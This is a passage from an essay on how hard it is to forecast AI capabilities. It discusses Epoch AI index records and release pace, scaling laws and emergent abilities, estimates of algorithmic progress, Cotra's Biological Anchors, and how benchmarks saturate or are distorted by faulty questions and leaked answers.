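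The count makes the lead look less stable than it is. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI beat its own record. Many of the margins are also tiny. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run by 0.3 points, when the 90% interval around GPT-4's score was about nine points wide. If a new leader counted only when the bottom of its interval was above the top of the previous leader's, GPT-4 would stay in front until o1-mini arrived in September 2024, and only six changes would remain. That test is stricter than statisticians normally use, and Epoch AI expects that a significance threshold would lengthen several leads only moderately. But even the last leader in the table is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier edition of the scores has GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Fable 5, and the later edition reverses their order. Epoch AI refits the index to all the data whenever new results come in, so old scores shift a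 little.

November 2026 was busier than any month in the table. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases in ten days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released three versions of Gemini 4, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, on 10, 12 and 18 November. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th. According to the blogger Zvi, Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind it on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the previous versions of the two models tied. A forecaster asked to name the leading model at the end of November would have needed to know which index would be used to rank the models.

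### Surveys and reports that age before publication

AI models can improve substantially between a survey and its publication. AI Impacts collected answers to a later survey of researchers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Assuming o1 was the leading model when the researchers replied, 11 models had set new records by June 2026, and the best score on Epoch AI's index had risen by about 20 points, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, the tasks that AI could complete had become about 16 times as long. The true number of records is probably higher, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

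Researchers who answered in December 2024 had never seen most of the models that a reader in September 2026 knows. The dates they gave may still be right and are as easy to score as before, but they are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

This loss depends on the length of the delay and the speed of progress, and has little to do with the number of launches. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), the record has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. However many launches there are, a 21-month delay means a loss of about 25 points at the first rate and about 10 at the second.

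The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, ran into the same difficulty. It first appeared in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. By October its leaders had decided that an annual edition was too slow and had begun publishing shorter "Key Updates" in between. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain the decision in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between the start of the year and October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

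Bengio and colleagues also describe how people get used to constant releases. Abilities that would have astonished users a year earlier now appear as minor items in a product update, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. So frequent releases can lead people to underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

### How single releases moved opinion

This may partly explain why GPT-5 disappointed many users and commentators when OpenAI released it in August 2025. It scored almost 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which was two months old, so anyone who had tried each new release saw a small step. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The name "GPT-5" probably added to the disappointment by leading people to expect a whole generation of progress in one launch,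 when o1 and o3 had already delivered much of it.

Talk of a slump followed that autumn. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed AI as "slop" in late October and said that AGI was another decade away. Other forecasters were also pushing their dates back, including the AI Futures Project, which revised *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. Also in October, Bengio and colleagues looked at the whole year and thought continued improvement was more likely than a plateau.

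The pessimists had some grounds for their view. From o3 in April to GPT-5 Pro in October, the ECI record rose at about 7 points a year, half its usual rate. Over the next nine weeks, it rose at about 27 points a year. Nobody at the time could have seen these exact figures, because later refitting has changed the scores. Still, a forecaster who assumed either rate would continue would have made a large error.

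Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. By December Karpathy had tried the new coding agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. His tone had changed strikingly in two months, but the comparison is consistent with his earlier estimate that AGI was ten years away. He was describing his own work, not giving a new date for AGI, and a tool can transform programming years before AGI arrives.

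Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said he had been wrong. Twyman reports that Wiblin had looked at the data and concluded that AI development was in a slump. Wiblin later reviewed what had changed and decided that Opus 4.5 was the main breakthrough. He pointed to the tens of thousands of programmers who had used it over December and become convinced that agents now worked. Twyman dates Wiblin's pessimism to early 2026, some weeks after the model's release. If that is right, even someone who followed AI for a living took some weeks to recognize the breakthrough.

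Some of the delay may be unavoidable, since people have to use a model before they know what it is good for. Boris Cherny created Claude Code, the Anthropic tool through which many programmers used Opus 4.5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes him saying that he removed his usual code editor only after realising he hadn't needed it for a few weeks. Cherny has an interest in praising the product, but this detail about his habits is more informative than the praise.

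Opus 4.5 isn't in the table of record holders because it scored just under 150, about three points less than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. A forecaster who watched only the index would have had no reason to single it out. Todd offers a possible reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that advanced mathematics drives much of Epoch AI's index, whereas Anthropic's internal version gives more weight to coding and long tasks. If so, the programmers were reacting to a real improvement that mostly didn't show up in the public index.

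By spring 2026 some people were worried that AI progress was speeding up. On Anthropic's internal index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been behind and was catching up. Anthropic might also have used far more training compute than usual, which would bring future gains forward without making the faster pace sustainable. He took more dramatic explanations seriously, including AI speeding up its own development, but considered them less likely. He argued that one model should barely change anyone's estimate of the trend, and suggested waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above it.

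The releases showed little sign of a lasting acceleration on the public index. Compared with a straight line through the records from o1-mini onwards, GPT-5.5 Pro was about a month and a half early and Fable 5 about two weeks early. No model had beaten Fable 5's score by early August, when the line predicted a record about 1.6 points higher. Cherny called Fable 5 the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5, while AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* described it as only a bit above the trend and not really unexpected. Both could be right, because Cherny was talking about his experience of using the model and AGI Friday was talking about graphs.

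### Why frequent releases might help

The same straight line also supports the argument that frequent releases don't make prediction harder. Between o1-mini and Fable 5, the gain from one record to the next varied from 0.3 to 6 points, and the wait from 16 to 104 days. Yet all 13 records fall within about 2.2 points of the line, which is less than two months of progress. The trend can be quite smooth even when launches are erratic, so a forecaster interested in the level a year from now can ignore most of the variation between launches.

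More frequent launches also make the public record a better guide to what AI can do. Suppose the best system inside the laboratories improves steadily by 14 points a year, and the public sees the improvement only when a company releases a model. With one launch a year, the public record falls up to 14 points behind, and 7 on average. With a launch every seven weeks, it is never more than about 2 points behind. The best public score on 31 December then depends much less on whether a company launches in December or January.

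Frequent releases also settle questions about the next model or score sooner, so forecasters find out earlier that they were wrong. Jacob Steinhardt seems to have learned from one wrong forecast, and someone who gets such feedback several times a year has more chances to improve. Frequent releases should also make a real change in the trend easier to detect. According to Epoch AI, the frontier was improving by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A forecaster who extended the old rate for two years from April 2024 would have expected a rise of 16 points, but the record rose by 34. Within the first nine months, however, o1-mini and o1 each added 6 points or more, which strongly suggested that the old rate no longer applied.

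The benchmark forecasts became more accurate as model releases became more frequent. In 2021, well before the current pace of releases, superforecasters badly underestimated exam scores. The AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks for 2025, a year in which the ECI record was broken seven times. The two groups and their questions differed, so the comparison can't show that frequent releases improved forecasts, but it does make it unlikely that release pace alone makes them inaccurate.

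### Why the extra data are worth less than they look

The 17 records provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many of the models are closely related. OpenAI made 12 of the 17, and several are versions of another model on the market. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, is GPT-5 with more computation for each answer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the two names for one underlying model with different safeguards. Rival companies' models are related too, since by late 2025 every major developer was using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, as Bengio and colleagues note. If that method stopped producing gains, progress would probably slow at all of the companies. By the rule of thumb for correlated errors, November's eight releases would provide less evidence than two independent ones if their average correlation were 0.5, and it could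 well be higher for models built in such similar ways.

Release dates are also commercial choices. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) places the launch of Fable 5.2 during a price war and shortly before Anthropic's first public sale of shares. Anthropic cut its price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process), undercutting GPT-6 Astra by 20%. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8. Anthropic's share sale followed on 19 November. This doesn't prove that either company changed its timetable, but a company may hold back a finished model, or rush out a modest update because a rival has just announced one. The time between launches is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research, and a cluster of launches or a quiet quarter can be mistaken for a change in that pace.

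Developers also decide which benchmark results to report, and may train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that training for particular tests can still make some models look more capable than they are.

A subtler bias would remain even if every company reported honestly. A record is the highest of many imprecise scores, and the highest score tends to come from a capable model whose score is also too high by chance. The 90% interval around Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a typical error of about 2 points. If several models were equally capable and their scores had independent errors of that size, the top score would overstate its model's ability by an average of about 1.1 points with two models, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with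 ten. The errors in the real index are partly shared between models, so the true effect is probably smaller.

This bias has little effect on a long trend. If the number of serious contenders stays the same, every record is inflated by a similar amount and the slope doesn't change. If the number of contenders doubled from five to ten over a year, that would add less than one point to a yearly rise of 14. The bias is more misleading for anyone who reads meaning into a single change of leader. Four of the 17 records beat the previous one by less than a point, a margin that luck could easily produce.

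## Why does knowing the training inputs not reveal what a model will be able to do?

Instead of extending a trend in past scores, forecasters can start from what goes into a model. Before training begins, the developer knows the model's size, how much data it will process and roughly how much computation the run will take. Outsiders can often estimate these figures. Researchers have found a rule that relates them to the model's average error when it predicts text, but they have had much less success using that error to predict what the model can do. If a known rule also related these figures to the model's abilities, forecasters would only need to predict budgets and chip supplies.

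### What scaling laws predict well

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a short fragment of text, by assigning a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A token assigned 50% has a loss of 0.69 and one assigned 10% has a loss of 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, data or training compute.

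The most widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | The loss at the end of training |
| *N* | The number of parameters, the adjustable strengths inside the model |
| *D* | The number of tokens in the training data |
| *E* | The loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable |
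| *A*, α | Constants for how much the model's limited size adds to the loss, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows |
| *B*, β | The same for the limited data |

Researchers estimate the five constants from smaller training runs. Training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*, so they can also use the formula to work out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. If α and β are both 0.3, for example, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow with the square root of compute, and the part of the loss above *E* shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.15. The formula therefore predicts that halving this part of the loss takes a hundred times as much compute.

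Shortly after GPT-4's main training run started, OpenAI made a prediction of the model's final loss that proved very close. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the formula the company used, which had compute as its only input and was fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's coding ability before training finished. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, into six groups by difficulty and forecast GPT-4's results on each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. But the method only worked for problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, so OpenAI was predicting how fast an existing ability would improve.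 The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no such forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Even the loss follows the formula only under certain conditions. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), led developers to increase model size much faster than training data, and several of the large models that followed had too little data for their size. The Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement between the papers to choices such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune each run.

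Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that tuning matters most in small models. They varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations. One emerged with 64, but they needed 256 for an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

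Developers don't always follow the formula either. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) notes that Meta trained its LLaMA models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. An outsider who knows only the compute budget therefore can't be sure of the model's loss.

### Fifty steps in a row

Loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them hardly matter. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted long documents well overall but often failed to retrieve information from the middle. Probably only a few tokens in a document depend on any one fact, so a model can predict all of those badly with little effect on the average.

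Useful work also tends to require many correct steps. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is *p*^50.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, small changes in a model's reliability per step can greatly change how often it finishes the task. Improving that reliability from 90% to 95% halves the error rate per step, but the model still nearly always fails the task. At 99% it usually succeeds. A forecaster who expects 98% reliability per step would predict that the model finishes the task about 36% of the time, but if the reliability turns out to be 99%, it finishes about 61% of the time.

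In real tasks, some steps are harder than others, and an agent that notices a mistake may be able to fix it. A model that gets 98% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes would do as well as one that gets 99% right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still listed poor recovery from basic errors in long workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. Better error recovery could make many long tasks feasible at about the same time, with little sign of it in the loss.

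### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks that require such an ability, including multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

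In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage, because many benchmarks give credit only for an exactly correct answer (summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). When researchers instead measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct tokens, the same models improve smoothly. Similarly, in the 50-step example, reliability per step may rise steadily for years, but a benchmark that counts only completed tasks will show almost no progress and then a steep climb.

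That explains some of the jumps, but probably not all. Du and colleagues found that certain abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with smoother scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their proposal to define an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears rather than by the size of the model. There is also evidence of abrupt changes within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next.

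*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but grows gradually on a finer one. For forecasting, the label matters less than what people could have measured beforehand. The finer test helps only if someone tracks its scores before the jump and knows how they translate into success on the real task. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues' reply is entirely right about a benchmark, the result can still surprise forecasters.

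### Can anyone predict benchmark scores from training?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often benchmark scores can be predicted from a model's loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, varied too much to judge, or improved suddenly.

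The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. In one project's data, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell as the loss improved, while another project's data showed a clean trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. The models were small, and the data came from only two projects, so 39% is not an estimate for frontier models.

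Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. Their formula is

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α,

where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests), *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the formula on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those they had fitted it to. Across twelve popular benchmarks the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

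The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models in a consistent way, usually with the same ratio of data to parameters. They also excluded results less than 5 points above random guessing from the fit because such results are noisy, so their formula is of little use before a model has made some progress on a task. At that stage, a forecaster who wants to predict when a new ability will appear has only the kind of results they excluded.

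Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty, because a model answers correctly only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Suppose one model gives the right option 40% and the most likely wrong option 35%. A second model also gives the right option 40% but gives a wrong one 45%, so it answers incorrectly, even though the two models are equally good if error is measured by the probability given to the right option. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that picking the top answer weakens the relationship between loss and score. It also reports successful forecasts, based on other measurements, for models with about 18 times as much compute.

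*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of pass rates on one benchmark were useful only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Frontier training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, so Apple's 6.7-fold test covers 13 to 16 months of growth, and a hundredfold gap covers about two and a half to three years. That would be a respectable range for a forecast, but making one requires a series of smaller models built with the same recipe.

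The recipe matters because two models with the same loss can have different abilities. According to Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper, models with the same loss do have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their size or design differs. But frontier developers change their data between models and rarely publish what they used.

### OpenAI's record of base-model error

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how far the loss (also called "log-perplexity") of the company's base models had fallen. The test data came from the company's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

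| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model in the table. Nobody could tell from those two percentages that the first model would hold a conversation and the second would resolve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki agrees that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will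 be.

Even the loss is hard to interpret because the constant *E* is unknown. If the lowest possible loss on this code is 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the error a model could still remove. If the lowest possible loss is 0.3, the same fall removes only 8%. Pachocki points out that progress will appear to slow as models approach the lowest possible loss, although each small gain may then bring a larger improvement in ability.

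In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 29 points. Someone who tracked only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stalled. thezvi attributes the gap to nearly all of the company's progress in those years coming after pretraining.

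Some of the flat stretch may be measurement error. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures are corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a better model with longer tokens could have the same loss per token as a worse one. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and with the same tokens, so that comparison is sound, but most laboratories' figures are not comparable in this way.

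The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and a jump in mathematics results followed. That timing fits Pachocki's view that lower loss brings new abilities. But thezvi cautions that many things were improving at once, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the jump came from the lower loss. A stronger base model also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways.

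### How reasoning models changed the calculation

The scaling law does not account for what happens after pretraining. This omission mattered much more once OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, because their gains come from reinforcement learning and from the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning does not change the loss, even though it greatly increases what a model can do.

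A forecaster now needs at least three inputs: the compute used for pretraining, the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the compute the finished model uses on each answer. The third can matter a great deal when answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. One success is enough to solve the problem if someone or something can recognise it, unlike the 50-step task, which a single failure was enough to ruin.

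Krajewski and colleagues found that the pass rate on HumanEval improved faster with additional attempts in models that had more training compute. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the benefits of training compute and extra attempts separately and add them up. More computation at the time of use also doesn't always help much. GPT-5 Pro uses more of it than GPT-5 but scored only 0.3 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

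Reasoning models also did not follow the historical relationship between inputs and scores. In Epoch AI's analysis of three measures of capability, the best overall fit gave reasoning models a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Forecasts based on the relationship between pretraining compute and capability before September 2024 would therefore have been too low.

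Pretraining continues to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that more pretraining compute was still improving models, and the training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen steeply this year. The balance between training inputs has shifted at least twice in about two years, each time after an internal decision at the labs.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Developers also get more from the same amount of compute by improving model designs, data and training methods. Forecasters usually treat this as a multiplier on compute, so a method that reaches the same performance with half as much compute counts as doubling "effective compute". Estimates of the yearly multiplier differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

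In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of about 44 between 2012 and 2019, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. An older study of six fields implied roughly 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which reviews Cotra's 2020 forecast, reports that Epoch AI estimates about threefold a year for frontier AI in recent years.

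Some informal estimates, based on how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an older model's benchmark scores, are far higher, at 16- to 26-fold a year or even more. These figures probably exaggerate progress in pretraining. Newer models may score well because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, because test questions leaked into the data, or because they had reasoning training that the older models lacked. Matching an existing model is also a different problem from building a better one.

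To see how this range affects a forecast, suppose a future system needs ten billion times as much effective compute as today's best, and physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure in the review.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years until the system is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 15 |
| 1.7-fold | 6.1-fold | 13 |
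| 3-fold | 11-fold | 10 |
| 16-fold | 58-fold | 6 |

The table's dates for the slow cases are too early. The first row requires developers to increase physical compute about 200-million-fold over the 15 years, and they would probably run out of money, chips or electricity first. If physical growth slowed, the dates in the upper rows would be delayed the most, so the true difference between a 1.3-fold and a threefold assumption is likely to be well over five years.

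AI itself may change the multiplier. Pachocki attributes most of the fall in OpenAI's loss this year to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he thinks a flood of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, a forecast that a past average does little to help us judge.

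### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, is the best-known attempt to forecast human-level AI from inputs. She started with the roughly 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, the leading model of the time. She then estimated how much more computation a dollar would buy each year, how quickly developers would increase their spending, and how much algorithms would improve. She multiplied these together to estimate the effective compute available in each future year.

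The other half of the calculation was how much compute a human-level system would need. Nobody knew, so Cotra used several guesses with some basis in biology. One was that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She weighted each guess by how plausible she found it. The probability of human-level AI by a given year then depended on the combined weight of the guesses that the compute available by then would satisfy. The resulting median was 2053, according to the review.

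Many people now think that is too late. According to the review, most current discussion focuses on dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Yet much of her reasoning has held up. Larger training runs have largely driven progress, as she expected, and her estimates of spending growth and the falling price of computation were fairly close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but that was a smaller omission.

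The review attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure is about 200%, or threefold. Including physical compute, Epoch AI estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

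Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model. She started from the 1.7-fold annual gain implied by Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition result, then lowered it. She reasonably expected slower progress toward a human-level system, because researchers could not yet test improvements on one as they could on a narrow benchmark such as image recognition. Such a system might also require progress on several separate problems.

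Her adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction, but it accounts for only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the evidence she started with. The review's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while many remained at the frontier. Later research suggests that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

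In 2023, Davidson published a version of the model in which AI could speed up its own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to the review, this feedback doesn't explain why Cotra's date looks late, because it had barely begun to have an effect when the review appeared.

It is too early to say how wrong the forecast was. In 2026, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The review can check Cotra's growth rates against five years of data, but nobody can check her estimate of how much compute a human-level system needs until someone builds one. If the true requirement is much higher than her guesses, it could offset the gains from faster algorithms, and a date near 2050 could still be right. If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have lowered the requirement, even the corrected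 model could predict too late a date.

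## Why do the tests stop working as models improve?

Forecasters who can't work out a model's abilities from its training have to rely on tests of finished models. A test is most useful for forecasting if its results stay comparable for several years, but few tests last that long. Models reach the top of the scale, researchers find faulty questions, and testers change the tasks or the software.

### Running out of questions

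A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This now happens quickly even to tests that experts designed to be extremely hard. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Even a model much better at mathematics than Astra could hardly score higher.

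The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored under 5% on the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 test when it was released in 2025 and were still far below the human level at the end of the year. The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in early September under the foundation's standard conditions.

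Even human-level performance depends on how it is defined. Some people solved essentially every ARC-AGI-2 task, but only 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. A forecast that AI will match humans on the test could therefore come true at a score of 62% or only at nearly 100%.

Benchmarks seem to suddenly stop working partly because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Within those limits, steady improvement tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Statisticians often straighten such a curve by converting the score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

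| Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 5% | −2.9 |
| 25% | −1.1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 2.9 |

If the log-odds rise at a steady rate, a score takes slightly longer to go from 0.5% to 5% than from 25% to 75%. Someone who saw the first rise and extended it in a straight line would expect going from 5% to 95% to take 20 times as long as that rise did. With the log-odds rising steadily, it would take only two and a half times as long.

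The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose by about one unit of log-odds a month from March to July, and at about the same rate from July to September. Progress was therefore fairly steady in log-odds, though it looked explosive in percentages. But three scores are too few to establish a pattern, and a forecaster in March had only the first.

A new benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because its scores can't simply extend the old benchmark's trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition for two years, but couldn't have used it to predict that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. Forecasting the scores of much later models is even harder, because nobody has yet written the tests that would challenge them.

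Log-odds don't measure ability itself either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "this model was a big leap" need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. A small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Scores can still usually rank models correctly, which is enough to forecast who will lead but not how fast AI will improve.

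### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Some benchmarks stop being informative well before scores reach 100%. According to research that Margondai and colleagues cite, 6.5% of the questions in the MMLU exam have errors in their official answers. A model that knew every correct answer would score about 93.5%, unless it had also learned the mistakes. Leading models already score above 90%, so small differences between them may have little to do with knowledge.

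SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, had a more serious fault. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no honest solution could pass those tests, the highest honest score was about 84%.

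This may explain why the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the 88% that the AI Digest's respondents had expected. The models may have had few fair problems left to solve. If so, the respondents were wrong mainly because they trusted the test, and they misjudged AI by less than the gap suggests.

Other faults push scores up. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. Margondai and colleagues describe further evidence of memorisation. Given only a description of a bug, models could identify the file containing it far more often in the benchmark's software projects than in others. The paper also cites an estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests had inflated success rates severalfold. A rise from 80% to 85% could therefore reflect better programming or more memorised answers.

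Correcting a benchmark helps future forecasters, but it means that old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. The rise from 5% to 97.6% is so large that the change hardly matters, but a rise of a few points between the two versions would mean very little.

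### One model, two scores

A score describes a model under particular test conditions. Costa (2026) writes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the score can also depend on the version of the benchmark, how the tester prompts the model, how much computation the model may use, and the judge. According to a study he cites, replacing one AI judge with another can change the scores of identical answers.

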